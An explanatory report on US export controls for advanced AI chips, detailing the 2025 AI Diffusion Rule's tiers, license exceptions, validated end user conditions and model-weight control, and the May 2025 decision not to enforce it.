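# The March 2026 US draft rule on AI chip exports compared with the AI Diffusion Rule

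## How the United States controls exports of AI chips

In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide license system for exports of advanced AI chips. The Trump administration declined to enforce it. In early March 2026 the press reported that the Trump administration had drafted its own worldwide license system. The Commerce Department denied that it was returning to the earlier design and withdrew the draft on March 13. Whether the draft revived the AI Diffusion Rule depends on the details of licensing, which build on a 2018 statute and on chip controls from 2022 and 2023.

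### Licenses and the law behind them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on "dual-use" items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act empowers the President to regulate exports for national security and foreign policy reasons, and directs him to do so mainly through Commerce, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. Under the Act, BIS keeps a list of controlled items called the Commerce Control List, requires licenses for them, and investigates violations. Its powers cover exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers between parties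 inside a foreign country.

The Act also bars BIS from collecting a fee for considering or issuing a license. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a report by the Congressional Research Service, raises this point in connection with an August 2025 arrangement in which BIS approved two chips for sale in China on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.

A license is permission for a particular transaction. The exporter describes the item, the buyer and the intended use, and BIS decides together with other departments, among them Defense and State. The form takes about half an hour by BIS's own estimate. Much more depends on the license review policy, which tells officials where to start:

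- Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to.
- Under a presumption of approval, they grant the license unless they find a reason for concern.
- Under case-by-case review, they start from neither position and weigh each application on its facts.

The review policy affects whether companies apply for a license. In January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of the Nvidia H200 and comparable chips from the United States to China or Macau. The exporter had to certify, among other things, that shipments of the product to China and Macau would not exceed half of those to US customers, and an independent US laboratory had to test the chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) forecast about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely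 to apply when refusal is not the default. Two rules that require a license for the same chip can therefore have very different effects on trade.

Some exports of listed items need no individual license. A license exception lets any exporter who meets its conditions ship without applying for one. For example, BIS created the Notified Advanced Computing exception in 2023 for powerful consumer chips and for chips somewhat weaker than the most restricted ones. An exporter sending such chips to China must notify BIS in advance, and BIS has 25 days to object. For most other destinations the exception covers, no notice is required. BIS can also approve a buyer in advance as a validated end user (VEU), so that suppliers can ship to it without a license for each delivery.

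### Total processing performance

To decide which chips need a license, BIS needs a measure of computing power that works across designs. Since 2023 it has used total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for multiplying two numbers and adding a third, a basic step of AI arithmetic. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts this step as two operations. Manufacturers' data sheets usually include the doubling already. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result from the formula counts.

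Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists about 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the chip's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The result is the same in 8-bit arithmetic, because the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long. The regulations don't count the doubled rates that Nvidia also advertises for data in which many of the values are zero. TPP adds up across chips, so a thousand H100s have a TPP of about 15.8 million. This lets a regulator use the same unit to set a limit for one chip, a data center or a whole country.

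The most restricted group of chips on the Commerce Control List, labeled 3A090.a, covers the powerful processors that fill AI data centers. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) places a chip in this group if its TPP is 4,800 or more. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls in the group if its performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimeters, is 5.92 or more. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if they are not designed or marketed for data centers, so most gaming chips are not covered. A companion entry, 4A090, covers computers that contain controlled chips.

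The density test is meant to stop manufacturers from avoiding the license requirement by splitting a powerful chip into smaller ones. If a manufacturer cut the H100 design into quarters and sold each as a separate chip, each quarter would have a TPP of about 3,950, below the 4,800 threshold, and a customer could wire them back together. But each quarter would have the same density as the whole chip, about 19 TPP per square millimeter, so it would still need a license wherever the whole chip did.

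### The controls of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had reason to expect companies to design chips that avoided its controls. Its first controls on AI chips, issued on October 7, 2022, applied to China and covered a chip only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at high speed. Nvidia then made versions of its A100 and H100 for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, with the connection slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service. In October 2023, BIS dropped connection speed from the test and added performance density. Nvidia responded with the H20, another chip for China, which fell below the new thresholds. BIS imposed a license requirement on the H20 in 2025.

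The 2023 rule, which took effect on November 17 of that year, also changed which destinations required a license. BIS applied the requirement to three of its existing country groups instead of only China and Macau: D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns) and D:5 (US arms embargoes). It excluded any country that is also in A:5 or A:6, two groups of closer partners. Israel, for instance, is in D:4 but is exempt because it is also in A:6.

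BIS counted 22 arms-embargoed countries at the time, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and treated Macau the same way. The controls also covered roughly twenty other countries in Country Groups D:1 and D:4, including the Gulf monarchies (Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman), Egypt, Jordan, Pakistan, Vietnam, Mongolia, and the former Soviet republics of the Caucasus and Central Asia. Together these are the "around 40 countries" mentioned in discussions of the chip controls.

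BIS required licenses for sales to countries such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam mainly so that the US government could see the sales before they happened, not to cut those countries off. It acted on reports that countries of concern were using third countries to obtain restricted chips, and wanted "greater visibility" into the trade, according to its press release announcing the rule, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023).

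BIS requires a license for chip exports to any company headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there, wherever the chips are going. If the requirement depended only on destination, a Chinese company could avoid it by buying chips through a subsidiary in a country not on the list. In 2026 exporters asked whether this headquarters test still applied after the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, and BIS said that it did (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*).

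For the most restricted chips, the 2023 rule worked as follows.

| Where the chips go | Buyer with no headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau | Buyer with headquarters or ultimate parent there |
|---|---|---|
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | License; presumption of denial | License; presumption of denial |
| The roughly twenty other listed countries | License; presumption of approval | License; presumption of denial |
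| Everywhere else | No license | License; presumption of denial |

Both later designs set out to change the bottom row, "Everywhere else", which included Japan and Germany as well as Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule of November 2026, finds an unacceptable risk of chip diversion in the last five. A Malaysian company could buy any number of H100s with no application and no notice to BIS. The headquarters test also applies only to who receives the chips, not to who uses them over the internet, so selling chips to that Malaysian company needed no license under the test even if it rented its computing power to a Chinese company. BIS knew of the problem in 2023 and asked cloud providers and others to comment on possible rules, but imposed none then.

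### Why the rules reach chips made in Taiwan

Factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips, including those that Nvidia designs in California. A chip can go from a Taiwanese factory to a server assembler and then to a data center in the Gulf without entering the United States, so the shipment may at first seem to be outside the Commerce Department's authority.

Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made item falls under US export regulations if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. The leading chip factories all depend on American design software and manufacturing tools, so in practice the regulations cover advanced AI chips wherever they are made.

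Each version of the rule also has a scope, which sets the destinations or buyers for which the link to US technology matters. In 2020 BIS wrote a version aimed at chips for the Chinese company Huawei. The October 2022 controls added a version for advanced computing chips, and the 2023 rule extended it to the three country groups. The Diffusion Rule made the scope worldwide, and BIS kept that scope while it repealed most of the rest of the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls this a major development. Without the worldwide scope, a worldwide license requirement would have much less effect, since many sales could go straight from Asian factories to foreign customers.

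### Interim final rules and White House review

Most US agencies must publish a proposed rule and take public comments before issuing a final version. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from this requirement. For its chip controls, BIS has generally used interim final rules, which are binding from their effective date, though the agency still takes comments and may revise the text afterwards. The rules of October 2022 and October 2023, the Diffusion Rule and the November 2026 rule were all interim final rules.

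BIS defends the practice by arguing that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and parts. Companies complained that the agency was regulating supply chains it did not fully understand. BIS received 43 comments on the 2022 rule as a whole, and the simpler chip thresholds of 2023 were partly a response to them.

Despite the exemption, Executive Order 12866 still requires BIS to send any "significant" rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget, for review before publishing it. OIRA circulates the draft to other departments, may meet with companies and other outsiders, and normally has up to 90 days to finish its review. It can clear the rule, ask for changes or return it, and BIS can withdraw the rule at any time. The January 2026 rule on the H200 counted as significant,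 but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which only prolonged an existing pause, did not.

OIRA publishes the title, stage and arrival date of a rule under review, but not its text. BIS drafts also have no proposed version for public comment, so outsiders can learn what they contain only from officials or a leak, as was the case in 2026. OIRA received a BIS rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation" on February 26, according to the blog Chemical Facility Security News (2026). The listing put it in the same rulemaking file as the Diffusion Rule, under a new name. This is weak evidence that the two rules are similar, because a plain repeal would have gone into the same file. The government had also promised, in its published agenda for the file, to rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule and issue "a more streamlined framework" in its place.

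## The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), generally known as the AI Diffusion Rule, took effect on January 13, 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office. The rule required a license to send the most restricted AI chips to any country. It lifted or eased that requirement for particular buyers, depending on where they were, who owned them, how much computing power they wanted and what security measures they would accept. It also required a license to export the weights of the most advanced AI models.

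### Why the Biden administration wanted a worldwide rule

BIS had based its earlier chip controls on the view that military and intelligence services in China and similar countries could use even a few advanced chips. The Diffusion Rule addressed the problem of large numbers of chips in all other countries.

Citing US intelligence and Homeland Security assessments, BIS argued that more capable AI models would help people without expert training make weapons of mass destruction, and would also support powerful cyberattacks and mass surveillance. Developers need large clusters of chips to train the most advanced models, and training produces a set of weights that a thief can copy and send anywhere. BIS concluded that it could slow the spread of the most dangerous models by controlling large clusters and weights, while leaving most other trade in chips and AI alone.

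BIS also pointed to public reports of Chinese companies buying restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries with no license requirement. In 2023, BIS had wanted officials to see where chips were going, and it now extended that aim to every country.

BIS also had reasons not to simply refuse exports. It accepted that the world would get the full benefit of AI, in medicine or education for example, only if trustworthy foreign companies could buy chips in large quantities. It also thought that American developers might have to build clusters abroad to keep their lead, and store their models there to serve foreign customers well. Much of the rule's complexity comes from trying to allow for all of this. BIS expected that spreading the technology in stages would give governments and companies time to understand the risks of each generation of models before the weights and the largest clusters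 spread worldwide.

### The three tiers

The regulation has no "tiers", but lawyers and journalists soon used the word for its three groups of countries.

**Tier 1** consisted of the United States and 18 allies. The European allies were the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The others were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS chose places where the government had taken measures against diversion and where companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served the common interests of the United States and its partners. It did not explain how it had applied these criteria to each country.

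**Tier 3** was the arms-embargoed countries and Macau. BIS left its treatment of them as it was, with a presumption of denial.

**Tier 2** covered all other countries, including India, Brazil, Singapore and the Gulf monarchies, but also Israel, Switzerland, and European Union members such as Poland, Austria and Portugal. The license requirement was new for Poland and Malaysia. Saudi Arabia and Vietnam had needed licenses since 2023, and for them the change was that BIS now capped the quantity.

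In a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Harithas (2025) contrasts the AI Diffusion Rule with the earlier "simple line drawn around China and a small handful of countries".

A buyer's tier depended on its ownership as well as its location. BIS looked at where a company and its ultimate parent were headquartered. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025), by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the example of Volvo. The carmaker is based in Sweden, a Tier 1 country, but the Chinese company Geely owns most of it, so BIS would have treated it as Chinese. The 2023 rule already had a similar test for companies with Chinese parents. Under the Diffusion Rule, the test also affected companies from Tier 2 countries, so an Indian company's data center in Paris did not qualify for the exception that BIS gave to French companies.

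Such a company could still apply for a license. In its summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the law firm Perkins Coie interprets the review policy as a presumption of approval if either the destination or the buyer's headquarters was in Tier 1.

### The exception for allies

Most Tier 1 buyers would not have needed a license, because BIS created an exception for them called Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). It had no quantity limit and covered buyers located in Tier 1 countries whose headquarters and ultimate parent, if any, were also in Tier 1 countries.

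The buyer, meaning the company that would own the chips, had to sign a certification once. Without BIS's permission, it agreed not to:

- pass the chips to any company located or headquartered outside Tier 1, or with an ultimate parent there;
- rent out computing power to such a company for training an AI model powerful enough to fall under the new control on weights;
- send the chips to any use or user that other parts of the export regulations prohibited.

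Before the first shipment, the exporter had to collect the certification and, if the buyer was receiving chips with a combined TPP of 253 million (about 16,000 H100s), send BIS a copy. The exporter also had to tell the buyer in writing, with every shipment, that the chips came under the exception. For a German company with a few thousand chips, the worldwide license requirement therefore meant one signed form and a written notice with each shipment.

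BIS narrowed the exception on January 16, the day after the rule appeared in the Federal Register. The amended text covers several categories of chip only if their designer is approved or authorized, according to *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* in the eCFR, the government's online version of federal regulations.

### Small orders and manufacturing

Outside Tier 1, the simplest route was the Low Processing Performance (LPP) exception, which let a buyer receive chips totaling up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a license. That is roughly 1,700 H100s, at about 15,800 TPP each. BIS considered this well below what a developer needs to train the most advanced models.

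The limit applied to the ultimate parent company and to deliveries from all suppliers together, so a buyer could not get more by ordering through several subsidiaries or from several sellers. The buyer had to certify that it had not used up its limit for the year, and the exporter had to send BIS a copy within 30 days of the shipment. For shipments with a TPP of 3.2 million or more (about 200 H100s), the exporter also had to notify BIS beforehand. Exporters had to ship directly to the buyer, because the exception did not cover sales through distributors or transfers inside a foreign country. Companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in Tier 3 could not use the exception anywhere.

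Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* notes that these small orders did not count toward a country's limit. BIS also did not restrict how many buyers in a country could use the exception. Thirty unrelated companies, each buying the maximum, could have imported more computing power in one year than BIS allowed their country in three years under the license system. They could not legally have pooled the chips under one owner, but the small-order limit applied to each company's holdings and did not cap the country's total.

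BIS also made an exception for the supply chain, called Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM). Chips pass through factories, server assemblers and warehouses in many Tier 2 countries before they reach a data center. Without an exception, each step would have needed a license or used up part of a country's limit. ACM let private companies outside Tier 3 receive chips to develop, produce or store chips and computers. These companies could not use the chips to train AI models. Companies controlled by a foreign government or with a parent in Tier 3 were not eligible. At least every six months, exporters had to record how many chips had entered and left each facility.

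BIS widened an older exception so that powerful consumer chips, meaning those not designed or marketed for data centers, could go to any country outside Tier 3 without an application.

### Country allocations

A Tier 2 buyer that wanted more than the small-order limit could apply for an ordinary license. BIS would approve applications by default until a country reached its allocation, and refuse them after that. Each Tier 2 country, regardless of size, had the same allocation, a combined TPP of 790 million (about 50,000 H100s) for the whole period from 2025 through 2027.

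The allocation set a single limit on the total number of chips licensed over the three years. BIS counted licenses from January 13, 2025, and left out chips that had arrived before 2025. Chips stopped counting toward the limit if they broke or if their owners moved or resold them elsewhere, which made room for replacements.

Because applicants in a country drew on the same total, BIS tried to stop companies from reserving more than they needed. An applicant had to submit a purchase order or an equivalent contract, though the contract could depend on the license being approved. Licenses generally lasted one year instead of the usual four. BIS also promised to publish how much of each country's allocation it had licensed, so that buyers could see how much was left.

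A government could get its country's allocation raised by up to 100%, to 1.58 billion TPP or about 100,000 H100s, if it assured the US government that it would protect advanced chips in line with US national security interests. The regulation gave little detail about what these assurances should contain, and its list of countries that had provided them was empty at publication. Companies could also start the process by asking for a higher limit in a license application and naming officials in the foreign government for the United States to contact. Tom's Hardware points out that the Diffusion Rule did not require anyone to invest in US AI infrastructure in return for chips.

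### Universal and national validated end users

BIS expected owners of the largest data centers in Tier 2 countries to seek advance approval as validated end users (VEUs) instead of using small orders or ordinary licenses. BIS had opened the VEU program to data centers in October 2024, and the Diffusion Rule divided it into two kinds of approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a page of questions and answers, explains that chips delivered to either kind of VEU did not count against the host country's allocation. Chips that the same company bought under an ordinary license did count.

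**Universal VEU status** was for companies with headquarters in Tier 1, such as the large American cloud providers. One approval let a company build data centers anywhere outside Tier 3, with 180 days' notice to BIS before chips went to a new site. BIS planned to decide complete applications within 30 days. The company had to keep most of its computing power in allied countries:

- no more than 25% of its total could be outside Tier 1;
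- no more than 7% could be in any one Tier 2 country;
- for a company headquartered in the United States, no more than 50% could be outside the United States.

An American company with universal VEU status and computing power equal to a million H100s could have put up to 500,000 H100-equivalents abroad, including up to 250,000 in Tier 2 countries and up to 70,000 in any one of them. To reach the 250,000 limit, it would have needed data centers in at least four Tier 2 countries. Placing 70,000 in Malaysia would have exceeded that country's entire standard allocation. A company a tenth of the size could have placed only 7,000 there. Because the limits were percentages of a company's total computing power and had no end date, a universal VEU that kept building in the United States could also keep building abroad.

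**National VEU status** was open to companies from Tier 1 and Tier 2. Each approval covered one country. BIS capped the computing power that each company could have installed in each country, rather than using percentages, and raised the cap over time.

| Period | Ceiling per company per country (TPP) | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, 1st quarter | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| 2025, 2nd quarter | 949,500,000 | 60,000 |
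| 2025, 3rd quarter | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 |
| 2025, 4th quarter | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| 2026, 1st quarter | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 |
| 2026, 2nd quarter | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 |
| 2026, 3rd quarter | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 |
| 2026, 4th quarter | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

BIS probably started from numbers of H100s and converted them to TPP, since the H100 figures are so round. It explained that the ceilings were based on an estimate of the cluster size needed to train the most advanced models, with a lag of about 12 months or one generation. A national VEU could therefore have built a very large data center, but BIS expected it to be a year behind the largest.

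Several national VEUs could operate in the same country, each with its own ceiling. BIS set no limit on their combined total, so a Tier 2 country with several approved companies could have hosted far more than 320,000 H100s, but BIS controlled how many companies it approved. The regulation is not entirely clear about the role of foreign governments. One provision allowed a company to become a national VEU only if its government had an arrangement with the United States, while another said officials could seek assurances from the host government before approving the company, but did not require them to.

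### What a validated end user had to do

The conditions for VEU status were set out in a long supplement to the regulation, reproduced in AGORA's archived copy, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). They covered much more than preventing chip theft.

A VEU's data centers had to meet the standards of FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest security level for cloud services that handle unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Each site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. The company had to be able to detect tampering with the chips and have a plan to prevent anyone, presumably including a foreign government, from seizing them.

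Other conditions aimed to separate VEUs from China. A VEU could have no ties to military or intelligence users that the export regulations restrict. It had to show that it did not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies based in Tier 3, and it had to report most of its Tier 3 investors. It had to escort anyone in its data centers who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a Tier 3 country, and look more closely at people who had worked for companies from those countries. It also had to prevent uses of the chips that enabled human rights abuses, such as censorship or unlawful surveillance.

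Every VEU had to report twice a year on its chips at each facility and let BIS inspect its records and sites. National VEUs also had to give BIS a list of their customers, except where the law prevented it, and show they could verify that the chips were still in the approved country. BIS suggested measuring how long signals took to travel between the chips and secure servers nearby, since the delay limits how far the chips can be from the servers.

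VEUs also needed BIS's permission to train a model in a Tier 2 country if it was powerful enough to fall under the weight control, or to rent out computing power for a Tier 2 company to train such a model. A national VEU in Malaysia could have had 320,000 H100s in 2027 and still have needed permission to train a proprietary frontier model. It could have trained smaller models and run existing ones for customers (inference) without permission.

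### How the caps shrink as chips improve

BIS set its limits in TPP, so a given limit allows fewer chips as each chip becomes more powerful. The number of chips is the limit divided by the TPP of one chip. For the standard country allocation:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,825 ≈ 49,900 H100s

AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,800, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules*, so the same allocation would have covered about 38,000 of them. The table repeats the calculation for the other limits and for hypothetical chips with two and four times the H100's TPP.

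| Limit | H100 | MI325X | Chip with 2 × H100's TPP | Chip with 4 × H100's TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 1,700 | 1,290 | 850 | 425 |
| Country allocation, 2025–2027 | 49,900 | 38,000 | 25,000 | 12,500 |
| Country allocation with government assurances | 99,800 | 76,000 | 49,900 | 25,000 |
| National VEU ceiling, 2027 | 320,000 | 243,500 | 160,000 | 80,000 |

The buyer keeps the same computing power, at least as measured by TPP, because 25,000 chips with double the TPP can do the same arithmetic as 50,000 H100s. But the buyer loses ground relative to everyone else. If the leading American developers replace their chips with the same number of chips twice as powerful, their computing power doubles, while that of a country that has used up its allocation stays the same.

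For this reason, the schedule of each limit matters as much as its size. In the first quarter of 2025, the ceiling for one national VEU was 633 million TPP, below the standard country allocation of 790 million. By 2027, BIS would have raised the VEU ceiling eightfold but left the country allocation unchanged, at less than a sixth of the ceiling for a single VEU. BIS openly intended the allocations to encourage companies to qualify as VEUs. The percentage limits for universal VEUs adjusted automatically, because better chips raise both a company's total computing power and the amount it may place abroad.

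TPP also leaves out some improvements. The Nvidia H200 has nearly the same TPP as the H100, about 15,800, but more memory and faster access to it, which helps with many AI tasks. A buyer could have switched from H100s to H200s and still bought about as many chips under the caps. The caps allowed fewer chips only when chipmakers improved the arithmetic speed that TPP measures.

BIS published limits only through 2027. It planned to review the limits for later years annually with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense. It could have raised them to keep up with better chips, but the formula made no such adjustment automatically.

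### The control on model weights

A company that cannot buy enough chips to train an advanced model might obtain one that someone else has trained. BIS therefore added a new entry to the Commerce Control List, 4E091, for the weights of AI models trained with 10²⁶ or more mathematical operations. BIS used training computation as a proxy for a model's capabilities and said it would consider better measures as they became available.

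The regulation includes a method for counting the operations. In a simple model, each weight takes part in about two operations when the model processes an item of training data, and about four more when the training algorithm works out how to adjust the weight. The total is therefore:

operations = 6 × number of weights × number of training items

For a language model, the items are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model with one trillion weights would reach 10²⁶ operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Operations in later rounds of training also count.

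BIS also anticipated that developers might stay under the threshold by having a large model generate training data for a smaller one. If more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer also had to count the operations used to generate that data. If the generating model's weights were unpublished too, the developer had to add the operations used to train it.

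A developer with the 1,700 H100s allowed under the small-order exception would need nearly five years to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. With 50,000 H100s, a whole country's standard allocation, in one cluster, it would need about two months. Both estimates assume training in 16-bit arithmetic with chips running at 40% of their rated speed, a plausible figure for a large training run. The small-order limit was therefore an obstacle to training such a model, and the country allocation was a much smaller one. BIS described the allocation as enough for any model "short of the frontier", which was consistent with these estimates only if the frontier moved well past 10²⁶, as BIS expected.

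#### Who could receive the weights

For companies headquartered outside Tier 1, BIS would review applications for weights with a presumption of denial. It reasoned that a single theft could give a hostile group permanent access to everything a model can do, because the weights could not be recovered. Having the weights also makes it easier to remove a developer's safeguards.

BIS made the AIA exception broader for model weights than for chips. It let Tier 1 companies also store weights at sites in Tier 2 countries if the sites met the main VEU standards for data security, AI-specific cybersecurity and staff vetting. An American developer could therefore have kept a copy of its model in a data center in Singapore to give customers there faster service. Those customers could have used the model over the internet, since BIS placed no new restriction on that access.

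The control also applied to some foreign models. Under a new foreign direct product rule, BIS regulated weights produced abroad if the developer had trained them on chips subject to US regulations. A closed model trained in the Gulf on Nvidia chips could need a US license before its developer sent the weights to another country.

#### Open models and the moving threshold

BIS did not control open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. At the time, it knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also judged that the benefits of open models, including for small companies and AI safety researchers, outweighed their risks for the moment.

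A developer could train an open model further, within a limit, without coming under the control. The rule's preamble gives the limit as 2 × 10²⁵ additional operations, but the control list gives it as 2.5 × 10²⁵. In both, the limit is instead 25% of the training operations if that is higher.

BIS also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open model, because there is little reason to steal a closed model when a better one is free. The effective threshold would have risen above 10²⁶ operations as open models improved, and BIS specified that more efficient training methods would not lower it. A developer could decide for itself whether its model was exempt, using BIS guidance or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS for a ruling.

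### The duties of cloud providers

A company can train a model without owning chips by renting a cluster from a cloud provider. If an American provider rents a cluster in Texas to the US subsidiary of an Indian company, no chips leave the country. When the training is finished, the provider gives the subsidiary the model's weights, and sending those weights to the Indian parent is an export.

BIS dealt with this case by adding to its list of "red flags", the warning signs exporters should look out for. If a cloud provider was helping to train a model above the threshold for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside Tier 1, it was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. If so, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer to. A provider that ignored the warning risked liability for aiding a violation.

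Combined with the promises that AIA buyers and VEUs had to make, this covered much of the market for training the largest models, but not cloud computing in general. Under these conditions, a Chinese company could still rent chips for inference or for training a model below the threshold, unless it was subject to restrictions on particular users, such as military and intelligence agencies. The conditions only narrowed the gap in the 2023 rule, under which a Malaysian company could rent out H100s to Chinese customers.

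### When companies had to comply

When the rule took effect in January 2025, BIS made the new license exceptions available and began counting exports against the country allocations. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with the license requirements for chips and weights, and BIS took comments until the same date. Chips in transit under a firm order on May 15 could be delivered under the old rules if they arrived by June 16. Companies had until January 15, 2026, to meet the most expensive VEU conditions, which covered data center security, AI-specific cybersecurity and staff vetting.

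BIS estimated that the rule would add only about 800 submissions to its workload, which suggests that it expected the exceptions and VEU approvals to cover most of the trade. This expectation was never tested, because BIS announced in May 2025 that its officials would not enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records.

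## The May 2025 decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule's license requirements, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it was rescinding the rule and ordering its staff not to enforce it. The press release did not repeal the rule, because an agency normally has to publish a new regulation to repeal an old one. BIS did not do so until November 19, 2026. For those eighteen months, the Diffusion Rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of federal rules, while BIS mostly acted as if it had been repealed.

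Commerce did not rescind the rule in 2025, though many accounts say it did. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) is an early example. The title of BIS's press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), made the mistake easy, but in the text BIS wrote only that it "plans to publish a regulation formalizing the rescission". In the web version, BIS wrote that Commerce had "announced" a rescission, and in a PDF version that it had "initiated" one. Commerce later explained that it had meant the start of a rulemaking process, and confirmed that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

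### Commerce's reasons and the promised replacement

BIS argued that the Diffusion Rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads BIS, promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" of sharing American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. In an earlier statement, quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised "a much simpler rule".

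In the press release, BIS did not address its argument from four months earlier that large clusters of chips outside the United States and its closest allies were a security risk. It also gave no date for the replacement and did not say whether it would keep a worldwide license requirement. BIS could have answered the objection about second-tier status with a worldwide system that had no tiers. The objection about burdens is harder to reconcile with any system that requires exporters to get permission for sales to friendly countries.

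The announcement also came before the end of the comment period. BIS (2025) received 67 comments on the Diffusion Rule.

### The three guidance documents

BIS issued three guidance documents on the same day, all mainly about China. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) describes them in detail.

In a policy statement on AI training, BIS warned that exporters might need a license to send chips to any country. This applied if they knew that the buyer would train a model for a company headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, and that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning also covered owners who passed on chips they already had, and Americans who helped with the training. BIS added that it might restrict foreign companies' access to US goods for supporting such training, even if they had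 broken no rule. The warning did not cover a Malaysian data center that rented chips to a Chinese company for ordinary commercial work.

The second document was a checklist for spotting smugglers and front companies. The research firm Kharon counts 11 warning signs, such as a delivery address in a residential area, and seven recommended checks, such as finding out who owns the customer. BIS also suggested written assurances that exporters could request from buyers. The assurances were voluntary, but BIS told exporters to treat a refusal as a possible warning sign.

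In the third, BIS warned companies that they would probably break US law by using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D chips. BIS presumed that the makers of these chips had used US technology without the required licenses. General Prohibition 10 of the export regulations forbids people to buy, use, store or service an item if they know it is connected to a violation. BIS made an allowance for anyone who obtained a chip only to analyze it.

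The guidance explained how BIS interpreted existing law. It did not limit the number of chips a country or company could buy. Because BIS was not enforcing the Diffusion Rule's caps, a Polish company could buy any number of H100s without a license, as it could in 2024.

### The Government Accountability Office decision

On November 19, 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether Commerce's announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The 1996 law requires agencies to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it takes effect. Congress then has 60 days to disapprove the rule through a fast-track procedure. If the President signs the disapproval, or Congress overrides a veto, the rule is void and the agency cannot issue another in substantially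 the same form.

The Act's definition of a rule includes most agency statements that set future policy, not just formal regulations. One exception is for internal procedures that do not substantially affect anyone outside the agency.

Commerce replied on January 30, 2026, that nothing in the press release was final. It relied on a test used by the federal appeals court in Washington, under which an agency's action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. Commerce argued that it had only announced the start of a rulemaking and told the public how it meant to use its enforcement discretion.

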